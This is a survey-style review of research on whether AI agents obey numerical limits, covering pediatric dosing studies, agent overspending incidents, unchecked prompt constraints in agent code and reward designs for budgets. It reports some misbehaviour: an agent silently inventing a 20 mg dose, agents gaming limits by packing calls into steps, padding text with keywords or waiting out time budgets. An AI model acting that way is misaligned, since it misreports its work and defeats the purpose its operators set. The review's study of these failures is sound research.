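Scores fell when models also had to know the correct dose. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (Abu-Farha, Abuzaid et al., 2025) tested four chatbots in August 2025 on 60 invented pediatric cases, half of which contained a wrong dose, frequency or drug. In English, GPT-4o judged 76.7% of the cases correctly, GPT-5 81.7% and Microsoft Copilot 86.7%. GPT-5 caught 27 of the 30 errors but also raised false alarms in 8 of the 30 correct cases. When retested two weeks later, it gave the same verdict in about 87% of cases. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's earlier perfect score doesn't carry over to prescribing in general. This is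 fair, because that score came from only nine calculations, which are weak evidence about prescribing in general.

### Kidney impairment and repeated runs

When the kidneys fail, many drugs stay in the body longer. A machine that filters the blood removes them at a rate that depends on its settings. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney failure who were on such a machine, one adult and two children. Between July and September 2025, six investigators entered the same prompts and compared the answers with doses they had agreed on from the literature. Each investigator also entered the prompts three times in one of the chatbots, using a new browser session each time.

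| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Matching pairs among three repeats, average | Average spread in the daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 2.25 of 3 | 50% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 0.25 of 3 | 108% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 1.5 of 3 | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 1.5 of 3 | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 0.5 of 3 | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 0.75 of 3 | 248% |

The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest dose, as a percentage of the lowest. ChatGPT's spread of 469% means that its highest daily dose was, on average, almost six times its lowest for the same patient. In the worst case, the spread was 1,000%, so the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. Claude's figure excludes the times it declined to recommend a dose.

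OpenEvidence, which its maker markets to clinicians, cited real sources every time, and this may explain much of its lead. In one answer, Claude correctly worked out how fast the machine would clear the drug from a 10 kg child, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without showing how it got there. That is less than half of the 80 to 120 mg per kilogram in the literature. Claude also described the dose as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the true rate.

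These patients are hard cases even for specialists, and the scores depend on which reference is used. Claude's agreement drops from 69.3% to 27.7% when its answers are compared with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Each chatbot's spread is based on a handful of prompts, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The prompts also set no maximum dose. They asked for enough antibiotic to keep its concentration in the blood above a certain level, so the study tests how well chatbots recall and calculate doses. The spread is still a good reason to test any dose limit over many runs.

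### Insulin already given

The most recent evidence on doses for children concerns insulin, which people with type 1 diabetes take to lower their blood glucose. A rapid-acting dose keeps working for several hours, and a second dose during that time can push glucose dangerously low. The amount still active, called insulin on board, rises with each dose and falls over time, so tracking it requires a record and a clock, as tracking a rate limit does.

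In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 messages in which a caregiver reports a child's high glucose reading and asks what to do right away. A model failed if it recommended an immediate dose without clearly warning the caregiver to account for insulin already given. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 34%. On a subset of 50 messages, the Claude chat interface failed on 58% and the ChatGPT interface on 98%.

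When the message mentioned a recent insulin dose or meal, the four models tested through APIs rarely failed. They evidently could account for earlier insulin, but often didn't ask about it when the message left it out. A harness that always supplies the recent doses would probably prevent many of these failures. No message contained a dose limit, so these failures weren't disobedience either.

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control insulin directly. In each of 212 simulated three-day tasks, the agent reads a glucose sensor, decides about once an hour what to do, and sends commands to a simulated insulin pump. The prompt lists the pump's limits, and the pump rejects commands that break them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines time in a narrow target glucose range, time with glucose too low, and glucose variability. OpenAPS, an open-source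 program that adjusts insulin by fixed rules, scored 71.2, and the other four models scored below OpenAPS.

The study reports no overall rate of rejected commands, which would have measured how often the agent broke the limits. It does describe one bad run. The tube that delivered a girl's insulin kept leaking, so much of each dose never reached her. The agent replaced the tube once, but when the leak came back, it kept requesting insulin instead of replacing the tube again. The pump rejected one of the agent's 60 dose requests because it came too soon after the last. Although nearly every request was within the limits, the treatment was poor, and the girl's glucose was in the target range only 11% of the time.

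Other designs also put a fixed check between the model and the pump. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), software tests every dose against the patient's own limits.

### Agents that place orders

The least studied of the three tasks is obeying a dose limit in the instructions when the agent can order the medicine. MedAgentBench, the benchmark used in two of the 2026 studies, has 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, and only three of them require a medicine order. Some tasks set a numerical threshold for acting, such as ordering a treatment only if a laboratory value is low, but that threshold doesn't limit how much to give.

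In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 of the benchmark's tasks five times each on two small open models. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the higher temperature, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. Some of the differences were technical, such as sending the order to the wrong address. But in 26 tasks the order was missing from at least one run, and in 3 the dose changed.

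In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same verdict, nearly always a failure, so the score didn't show the variation. Neither model passed all five runs of any task in which its orders varied, and a stronger model might be much more consistent. The benchmark also sends the agent a success message even when the real record system would reject the order, so an agent keeping a running total of doses would count medicine that the patient never received.

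An agent may also fill in a missing instruction from memory. In an example from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent had to read a patient's dose from a physician's order, but neither the order nor any other file contained one. The agent's program returned 20 mg, as a standard adult dose, with no indication that this was a guess. The required output format left no obvious way to report a missing dose, which may have encouraged the guess.

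*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) also uses an outside standard. It counts how often a model recommends doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that are extreme under rules based on expert practice. This measures whether the treatment is safe by those rules, but doesn't test whether an agent obeys a numerical limit in its prompt.

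The missing experiment would be fairly simple. The instructions would say "never more than 3,000 mg of paracetamol in any 24 hours", the ordering tool would accept any amount, and a simulated patient would still be in pain after the third dose. Giving some agents the correct 24-hour total, as in the office-supplies example, would distinguish agents that miscalculate from those that disobey the limit.

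### Model judges and wrong doses

Developers increasingly use a second language model to judge whether an agent's actions were correct and safe. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this by taking 193 correct records of MedAgentBench tasks and making 416 copies with one error each. Eighteen copies had a dose ten times too high or too low. Another 60 kept the number but changed the unit, for example from milliequivalents, a measure of electrical charge, to milligrams. Six open models then judged the originals and the copies separately. Their score was

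Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything catches every error but has a Δ of zero.

The judges' results depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, Δ was about zero, although they flagged 56% of the correct originals. When they saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital system's replies, Δ rose to 0.75. Seeing the reasoning did not improve their results overall, and it made them worse at noticing when an agent had misreported a value from the record.

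| Error | Caught by the average judge | Caught by a majority of judges | Caught by a rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Unit changed | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Value from the record misreported | 49% | 35% | 70% |

MedGemma 27B was the only judge to miss any overdoses, failing to flag four of the nine tenfold ones. It is a version of Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training, but the ordinary Gemma flagged all nine. Nine cases is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a medical model is the safer judge.

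Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had noted that the agent's figure contradicted the record. False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. If one run in a hundred contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

The high detection rates for doses come from tests that used large, artificial mistakes. Ghafouri started from 34 correct medicine orders, 32 of them scripted rather than produced by an agent, and every wrong dose was off by a factor of ten. A total of 3,500 mg when the limit is 3,000 mg is a much smaller error, and to find it a judge would have to add up the earlier doses rather than notice one implausible number.

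## Overspending in deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers choose the limit, give it to the agent and record every run. Evidence from deployed systems is patchier. Most of it consists of bug reports and news stories that begin with a surprising bill and often leave out what the agent's instructions said. Such a bill can come about in three ways:

- The instructions stated a limit, and the agent exceeded it.
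- The software had a limit but failed to apply it.
- Nobody set a limit.

Only the first is disobedience, and it is the one that published incidents document least.

### 63 reports of overspending

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents ran up unexpected costs. The incidents come from 21 software projects, mostly agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. All are public issues from 2023 to April 2026 on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report bugs. The paper also proposes a software library for enforcing budgets, so the catalogue serves partly to show why one is needed.

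Khan started with popular projects that either offered a setting for cost or tokens or had an issue about runaway costs. The search terms included "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". In the first round, the search returned about 950 issues. A language model filtered them for relevance to cost, and a person classified the rest and kept 76. In the second round, a person searched without the filter and kept 33. After a few later changes, the catalogue had 110 entries:

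- 63 confirmed incidents
- 28 cases where a project's maintainer acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken
- 14 requests for a budget feature
- 5 borderline cases

"Confirmed" means that a user reported reproducible symptoms of overspending. It doesn't require a bill, or even a figure for the loss.

To test the classification, a second rater labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests, without seeing the first rater's labels. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, which is strong agreement (Cohen's kappa = 0.84). This doesn't validate the figure of 63, because the two bug labels cover 82 of the 110 entries and Khan reached 63 through a separate sorting that the agreement test didn't score.

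The reported losses are modest compared with those in news stories. The largest, about $2,150 from a single user, makes up most of the catalogue's total in dollars, so an average loss would not be very informative.

### Eight kinds of failure

Khan also sorted the entries by what went wrong. The counts cover all 110 entries, including the feature requests.

| Kind of failure | Entries | What happens |
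|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | A failed step repeats, and every attempt costs money |
| Poor cost reporting | 22 | The software hides or miscounts what calls cost |
| Growing context | 13 | The text sent to the model keeps getting longer |
| Growing storage | 13 | Stored data multiplies the cost |
| No working budget | 12 | The framework has no overall budget setting, or has one that stopped working |
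| Delegation | 11 | Several sub-agents spend at once |
| Dropped settings | 6 | The framework discards settings meant for the model's provider, without warning |
| Images and other media | 6 | Media files take up far more tokens than expected |

The boundaries between these groups are blurry because one incident can fit several of them. A retry loop, for example, also lengthens the conversation that the harness resends at each step. When a second rater assigned all 110 entries to groups, kappa was only 0.44. The raters agreed well on poor cost reporting (0.78) and fairly well on media (0.65), but less on the others.

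When an agent delegates work to sub-agents, they can overspend a shared budget even if the software checks it. Suppose three sub-agents share $100, and each is about to make a call that costs $40. If all three check the total before any of them has recorded its spending, each finds the full $100 available and goes ahead. Together they spend $120, even though every check was correct when it was made and no model ignored an instruction.

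### Was there a limit to disobey?

Khan doesn't count how many incidents involved a limit stated to the model, a limit that the software failed to apply, or no limit at all. Readers can't derive those numbers from the existing categories. By type of case, 42 of the 110 entries concern a missing or broken budget feature, but only 12 belong to the group for that kind of failure.

The entries that Khan describes individually are more informative. Their limits are software settings rather than sentences in a prompt. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, the software failed to apply a token limit because the component meant to enforce it didn't run on every pass through the agent's loop.

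Other costs arose in parts of the system that the agent doesn't control. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because a fault made the program compact the conversation repeatedly. The harness controls when compaction happens, so telling the model to spend less would probably not have helped. In another Mastra case, a component that uses a second model to observe the agent's run sent that model up to 2 million tokens in a single call. An agent would not have detected this cost by counting its own tool calls.

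At least one entry describes a limit that stopped the agents. An example in the documentation for Pydantic AI, another framework, failed because its agents reached the default token limit.

*AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes a much larger loss, which Churchill summarizes in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts and gave it read and write access to its billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem. It made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges, and disrupted live transactions.

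That is more than 250 calls a minute, so the agent was probably making many at once. The average cost was at most

$50,000 / 15,000 ≈ $3.33 per call

At that price and speed, the agent would have passed a $500 cap after about 150 calls, in just over half a minute. A person watching the bill could hardly have reacted in time.

Churchill attributes the loss to a missing limit, arguing that nobody had told the agent what "too far" meant. This reading is reasonable, but the summary doesn't quote the agent's instructions.

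| Reported case | Limit stated to the model | Limit in software |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent, about $50,000 | None reported | None reported |
| Claude Code compaction, $235 | None reported | None reported |
| Mastra token limiter | None reported | Present, but not applied on every pass |
| Pydantic AI example | None reported | Present, and it stopped the run |

"None reported" doesn't mean that no limit existed. Still, none of these cases is evidence that an agent read a limit and ignored it.

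The choice of source probably contributes to this, because people use issue trackers to report faults in software. Someone whose agent spent $8 after being told to spend at most $5 may blame the model or the wording of the prompt, and never file a bug report with the framework. Such a catalogue could therefore miss this kind of overspending even if it is fairly common.

### Why incidents don't give a violation rate

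Incident reports aren't enough to calculate a violation rate, because nobody knows how many runs there were or how many of them had a limit. The rate would be 0.63% if the 63 incidents came from 10,000 runs with a limit, but 0.00063% if they came from 10 million.

The numerator is also uncertain, because many people who overspend never report it and a single entry can represent many users. One of the two Claude Code entries refers to at least ten other issues with the same symptoms.

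To reduce the selection problem, Khan chose 20 popular agent projects without first looking for signs of cost trouble. Khan read 186 of 3,461 issues and found 63 that qualified, coincidentally the same number as in the main catalogue. They came from 12 of the 20 projects (60%). This is good evidence that such problems are widespread among projects, but it doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend. Only one person classified the issues, and the evidence for more than half of the 63 was just the title and first comment.

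The number of catalogued cases rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but developers also built many more agents and filed many more issues, so the yearly counts can't show a trend either. Khan draws no conclusion from the increase.

People are also more likely to report failures than successes, since they seldom have a reason to file a bug report when a budget stops an agent at $20. Khan found no case in the catalogue in which something prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but this is to be expected in a collection of overruns.

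Large losses get the most attention. Much of the Mandiant report deals with attackers and security tests, but Pogorelec's (2026) trade publication article about it was headlined *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. An agent that goes $3 over its budget doesn't make the news, so estimates of overshoot based on news stories would be far too high.

Incident reports can reveal how systems fail. A short benchmark task is unlikely to expose a compaction loop or a race between sub-agents, because both depend on long runs or on several agents working at once. One well-documented case is enough to show that such a failure is possible, and researchers can then reproduce it and measure how often it happens.

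### Constraints that nobody checks

Unlike incident reports, source code lets researchers examine every place where a program relies on a model, whether or not anything went wrong there. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found 496 places where the programs call a model and recorded 5,017 constraints on those calls.

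They sorted the constraints by how firmly the program holds the model to them:

- A prompt-only constraint appears in the request to the model, and the program never checks it.
- A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests, rejecting or repairs a reply that breaks it.
- A capability-bound constraint can't be broken, for instance because the program never gives the model access to a forbidden tool.

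A stated limit is a prompt-only constraint that contains a number. AI agents extracted the constraints from the code. Two human reviewers independently checked a sample of 1,474 and agreed on nearly all of them.

Overall, the programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code. But of the 1,617 constraints that concerned the request itself, such as its instructions and the requested format, 67% were prompt-only. Code could not have checked all of these, since no simple program can tell whether a model has "reasoned carefully". However, 268 of the prompt-only constraints, about a quarter, were of a kind that code can always check, such as the maximum length of a list or a set of permitted names. They were spread over 27 of the 40 agents.

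TradingAgents, a program in which several models play the staff of a trading firm, tells its market analyst to choose at most eight indicators from a list of exact names. The code then checks only that the reply contains a tool call. That check would not catch a ninth indicator, although counting the indicators would take one line of code.

Prompt-only constraints were nearly as common where more was at stake. They made up 20.5% of constraints where a model's reply could determine what the program did next, and 22.1% elsewhere.

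These figures describe how developers write agents, not how models behave. A model may keep to an unchecked limit every time, and Weng and colleagues don't report how often models broke the 268 constraints or how many of the constraints were numerical. Many of them may also matter little. The researchers separately worked out which constraints each call needed, without looking at the code, and found 1,697 gaps between those and the ones in the program. Only 43 arose mainly because the program left a necessary check to the prompt. Much more often, the program checked something but missed certain values or situations.

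An enforced limit can still fail if the check behind it is incomplete. SWE-agent, which repairs software, allows one action per reply but enforces this rule only when the model replies in one particular format. In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, a check correctly marked a click as forbidden, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the result. A spending cap could fail in the same way if the harness calculated that a purchase would exceed the budget but the payment code never used that calculation.

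## Training models to keep within limits

If agents often exceed limits that nothing enforces, developers can try to train the model to keep to them. Researchers have done this for answer length, running time, and an agent's number of steps and tool calls. Training made violations less common, but not rare enough for developers to rely on training alone. What a model learned depended heavily on how the reward treated violations.

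### Learning from a checkable reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, something scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. The reward is checkable if an ordinary program can compute it, for example by running tests on code that the model wrote. Most of the work below uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close variant:

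1. The model attempts the same task several times, say eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed, one after 6 tool calls and the other after 14. The average reward is 0.25, so both score 0.75 above it, and training encourages them equally despite the eight extra calls. If retrying within an attempt sometimes makes it succeed, training will favor retrying. Ye and colleagues suggested this explanation for why models overlook limits on tool calls, but did not test it.

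In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on task success alone while showing it a budget in every prompt. The agent did better than the untrained model, but it spent about the same whatever the budget was. This suggests that showing an agent the budget during training isn't enough if the reward doesn't depend on it.

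### Rewarding a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added the sentence "Think for N tokens" to mathematics problems, with N chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. For an answer of n tokens, the reward was

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − n|

After 700 training steps, they trained the model for another 120 with a second reward, meant for maximum lengths:

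reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (N − n) + 0.5)

Here "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table shows both rewards for a request of 1,000 tokens, assuming α is also 0.0003.

| Answer | Exact-length reward | Maximum-length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
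| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −0.15 | 0 |

The second reward penalizes length gradually, with no sharp drop at the limit. A correct answer that runs one token over receives almost the same reward as one that stops in time, and a correct answer 500 tokens over still scores higher than a wrong answer within the limit. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty because a sharp cutoff would give the model less to learn from. But this penalty trains the model more to prefer shorter answers than to stay within a cap.

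On mathematics, the exact-length model's answers averaged within about 3% of the requested length. This average understates the typical error because long and short answers cancel out. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, or about 180 tokens on a request for 1,000. The model matched requested lengths less accurately outside mathematics, with average errors of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. Another 500 steps of training cut the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10% and roughly halved the average errors elsewhere, but slightly lowered the share of problems solved at the larger budgets. These measures don't include a violation rate.

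Training helped the model use a small token budget well. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of a similar model whose reasoning the software cut off at the limit. The cutoff often interrupted that model halfway through a long argument, whereas the trained model could plan a shorter one.

Companies have adopted similar methods. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a reasoning model from the Korean company Naver with both of these rewards, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 trained a separate version for each of several effort levels, with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, and then combined the versions into one model.

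### Other instructions that a program can check

A length limit is one of many instructions that a short program can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 kinds of these instructions from an existing test called IFEval and 29 new ones, such as "use at most N sentences" or "mention this word at least N times". It then tested the models on IFBench, a new benchmark with 58 kinds of constraint that were not in the training data. The table gives the results for a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

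| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all constraints (seen in training) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFEval, length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| IFBench, all constraints (unseen) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |

The training clearly carried over to new constraints, but the model still failed more than half of them. Counting, the category closest to a limit on tool calls, improved by less than 8 points, the smallest gain of any IFBench category reported. *VerIF* (2025), which used similar training, also found gains on kinds of constraint not covered in training, but larger gains on those that were, including length.

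How well a model follows a numerical limit also depends on the range of numbers in its training data. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with similar changes to the other constraints. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. By analogy, an agent trained only on budgets of $100 to $1,000 may handle a $20 budget less well. The analogy is loose because the constraints in the study apply to the text of a single answer, so the model doesn't have to track a running total of purchases.

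### Finishing on time

*Timely Machine* describes training for time limits in two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on examples in which larger models worked under various time budgets. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

- A late answer earns nothing.
- An answer that is on time but wrong earns a small fixed reward.
- An answer that is on time and correct earns the fixed reward, a reward for accuracy and a bonus for using the available time.

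The bonus is proportional to

sin(π/2 × time used ÷ time allowed)

The reward reaches 71% of its maximum at half the allowed time and 99% at nine tenths. Using the last tenth adds very little, while a late answer loses the whole reward, so there is good reason to leave a margin.

During training, the researchers also scaled the reported thinking time up and down to imitate slower and faster machines.

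The model was tested on three sets of questions with only 75% of the time it would normally take. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Share of answers on time | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO without time limits | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
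| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the time reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The time reward added a few points on two tests and nothing on MATH, and the final model was still late on nearly half of the questions. It learned to check the timer on every question, which the original model did on only 53% of the AIME problems.

The third row is also relevant to Ye and colleagues' hypothesis. Ordinary GRPO, which didn't reward punctuality, reversed much of the gain from fine-tuning on AIME and all of it on MATH. The AIME drop would be only four problems out of 30, but there was a drop on all three tests.

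### When the average meets the limit

A natural way to build a budget into training is to maximize the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within the budget, B:

maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ B

"Expected" means the average over many runs, and this is the weakness of the rule. Suppose the limit is $100, and an agent spends $80 in nine runs and $180 in the tenth. The average is

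(9 × $80 + $180) / 10 = $90

The agent satisfies the constraint on average because its cheaper runs offset the expensive one. But one run in ten still breaks the user's limit, and the user gets a $180 bill.

One alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty, c, for every violation:

maximize E[reward] − c × P(cost > B)

Under this rule, an agent gains from breaking the limit whenever doing so raises its expected task reward by more than c. A developer can't easily predict what violation rate a given penalty will produce.

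Another is to set the highest acceptable violation rate, δ, directly:

maximize E[reward] subject to P(cost > B) ≤ δ

In practice, the training software can pursue this bound with a penalty that it adjusts as it goes. When violations are more frequent than δ, it raises the penalty:

new penalty = old penalty + β × (observed violation rate − δ)

Here β sets the size of each adjustment, and the penalty never drops below zero. Three sets of ten runs show how the rules differ under a $100 limit.

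| Costs | Average cost | Violation rate | Total fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at $80, one at $180 | $90 | 10% | 1 × c |
| Nine at $10, one at $900 | $99 | 10% | 1 × c |
| Ten at $101 | $101 | 100% | 10 × c |

A bound on violation probability counts the $180 run and the $900 run equally, so a developer who cares about overshoot also needs a penalty that grows with the excess. The bound can also hide violations if it covers many users at once. Lamb and colleagues apply it separately to each budget, so that an agent can't make up for breaking tight budgets by keeping to generous ones. But their bound still averages over tasks, so someone who always assigns hard tasks may see a violation rate far above δ.

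### Training agents on budgets

Lamb and colleagues compared ten reward designs on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In their main setting, AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to do everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service. The prompt gave a budget for steps, tool calls or tokens, and the harness showed the remaining amount after every turn. A step is one agent turn, which can include several tool calls. They trained a separate agent for each resource and varied the budget from run to run.

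All the designs in the next table give 1 point for solving the task within the budget and 0 for failing within it. They differ in how they treat runs that go over the budget. The last column compares the share of tasks solved within the budget. It shows each design's average gap, in percentage points, from the best design at each budget, across eight experiments, including some in a simple grid game.

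| Design | Solved, over budget | Failed, over budget | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run at the budget | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | 7.56 |
| No credit | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Fixed penalty | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Adjusted penalty, Λ | 1 − Λ | −Λ | 7.46 |
| Adjusted penalty plus one for overshoot | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.92 |

The fixed penalty generally produced the fewest violations when nothing stopped the agent at its budget, but it also cost some successes. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent is close to its budget and can either give up, for 0 points, or make one more attempt. The attempt succeeds within the budget with probability p, and otherwise takes the agent over. With no credit for overspending, the expected score is p, so trying is always worthwhile. With the fixed penalty, it is

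p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and the agent should try only if its chance of success is above one half. For a research assistant with a token budget, that may be too cautious. For an agent that pays bills, it may not be cautious enough.

Stopping runs at the budget during training worked less well than letting them continue past it and giving them no credit. A model that is stopped at the budget never takes actions beyond it, so training cannot discourage those actions.

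The adjusted penalty did poorly by itself. One possible reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If all eight attempts at a task go over budget, each loses the same Λ, so the subtraction cancels the penalty. If all eight also fail, the model learns nothing from them. A penalty for overshoot avoids this because it depends on the size of the overrun.

The better designs also worked with budgets that weren't in the training data, on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on a separate personal-assistant benchmark, although the researchers tested the last two only with step budgets. By contrast, the usage estimates that Lin and colleagues trained a model to make carried over poorly to new tasks. Perhaps acting on a meter is easier than predicting how much a job will need. No design kept every run within its budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that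 a strict budget still needs a cutoff when the agent is in use. They also tested only two sizes of one model family, mostly with a single training run for each design, so small differences in the table may not replicate.

*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a search agent that learns to work within a budget without being shown how much is left. During training, a scaffold tracks the budget and prompts the agent to plan its searches, and the researchers gradually remove this scaffold. Afterwards, the agent needs only the total budget. It outperformed the methods they compared it with at every budget tested, including budgets it hadn't seen in training.

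None of these agents trained with money. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is a poor fit for paid tools, because their quality and reliability can change after training. Collecting the training data would also mean paying for many real calls. The paper proposes that an agent instead simulate the likely results and costs of its tool calls before making them. This is a good argument against relying on training to decide which tools are worth their price, but a weaker one against training an agent to stop at $100, since that rule stays the same when a tool gets worse.

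### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, because they reach it only through a company's API. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, search for a better system prompt and leave the model alone. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Run the agent with each prompt in a pool, and measure its success rate and average costs.
2. Score each prompt by its success rate minus a weighted sum of the amounts by which its costs exceed their thresholds.
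3. Have a language model rewrite some of the prompts, after showing it examples of what went wrong and the current weights.
4. Raise the weight of each constraint that the best prompts still break, lower the others, and keep the best prompts for the next round.

The main tests ran GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The thresholds covered requests for a human colleague, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and the length of the prompt. CAPO met all the thresholds in all six combinations of model and company, while each of three other prompt optimizers did so in at most one. For GPT-5.1 in the telecom tests, excess tool calls fell from 82.7% to 35.2% (the threshold was 80%), and the success rate rose from 60% to 75%.

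Success rates rose in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, the airline tests with GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 55% to 45%, although the paper's text describes it as a tie. The scores are multiples of 5 or 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that each test had only 20 or 40 tasks, so the individual changes are uncertain.

With CAPO, as with the $90 average, single runs can exceed the limit even when the average stays within it. In the airline tests with GPT-5 mini, excess tool calls averaged 104.9%, just under the 105% threshold, so some runs almost certainly went well above it. The method suits an operator who wants to control the total cost of thousands of conversations, but it doesn't give any one user a cap. Dong and colleagues say it can't replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions.

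### Giving up, underspending and gaming the count

Training can reduce violations by making an agent worse at its job. For comparison with their prompt search, Dong and colleagues trained agents directly, with fixed penalties for excess tool calls and requests for human help. These are the success rates for Qwen3 32B:

| Tests | Before training | Milder penalties | Stricter penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
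| Airline | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Retail | 45% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Telecom | 25% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

Every trained agent in the table met all its thresholds, including the one that solved no tasks. In the telecom tests, the agent trained with stricter penalties made about 17% fewer tool calls than the reference solution, which is consistent with giving up early. But the airline agent made nearly twice as many calls as the reference, so it failed for some other reason. When the smaller Qwen3 8B was trained with the stricter penalties, it solved no telecom tasks and still exceeded its limit on tool calls.

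Underspending does less harm when extra work adds little. After training with the maximum-length reward, Aggarwal and Welleck's model often used as little as half the tokens of the exact-length version and solved more problems. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, however, agents that spent more generally solved more tasks, so stopping well short of the budget would have meant solving fewer.

A reward for using the whole budget creates the opposite incentive. Under the time reward in *Timely Machine*, a model that has the right answer halfway through the allowed time can raise its bonus from 71% to 99% of the maximum by waiting until 90% of the time has passed. In one published example, though, the model answered after 1.36 of the 5.31 seconds allowed. Some of the agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied did sleep until their time was up, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a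 similar reward taught them to.

An agent can also stay within a limit but defeat its purpose. With a budget of 10 steps, the better agents trained by Lamb and colleagues made about 1.9 tool calls per step, while the agent trained on success alone made about one. The prompt recommended combining calls, which is efficient if the operator wants to save steps. But if the operator had set the limit to protect a busy server, 10 steps could produce about 19 requests.

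Pyatkin and colleagues give a more blatant example. They asked a trained model how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. They also required at least 972 words, certain keywords and several highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never addressed the question.

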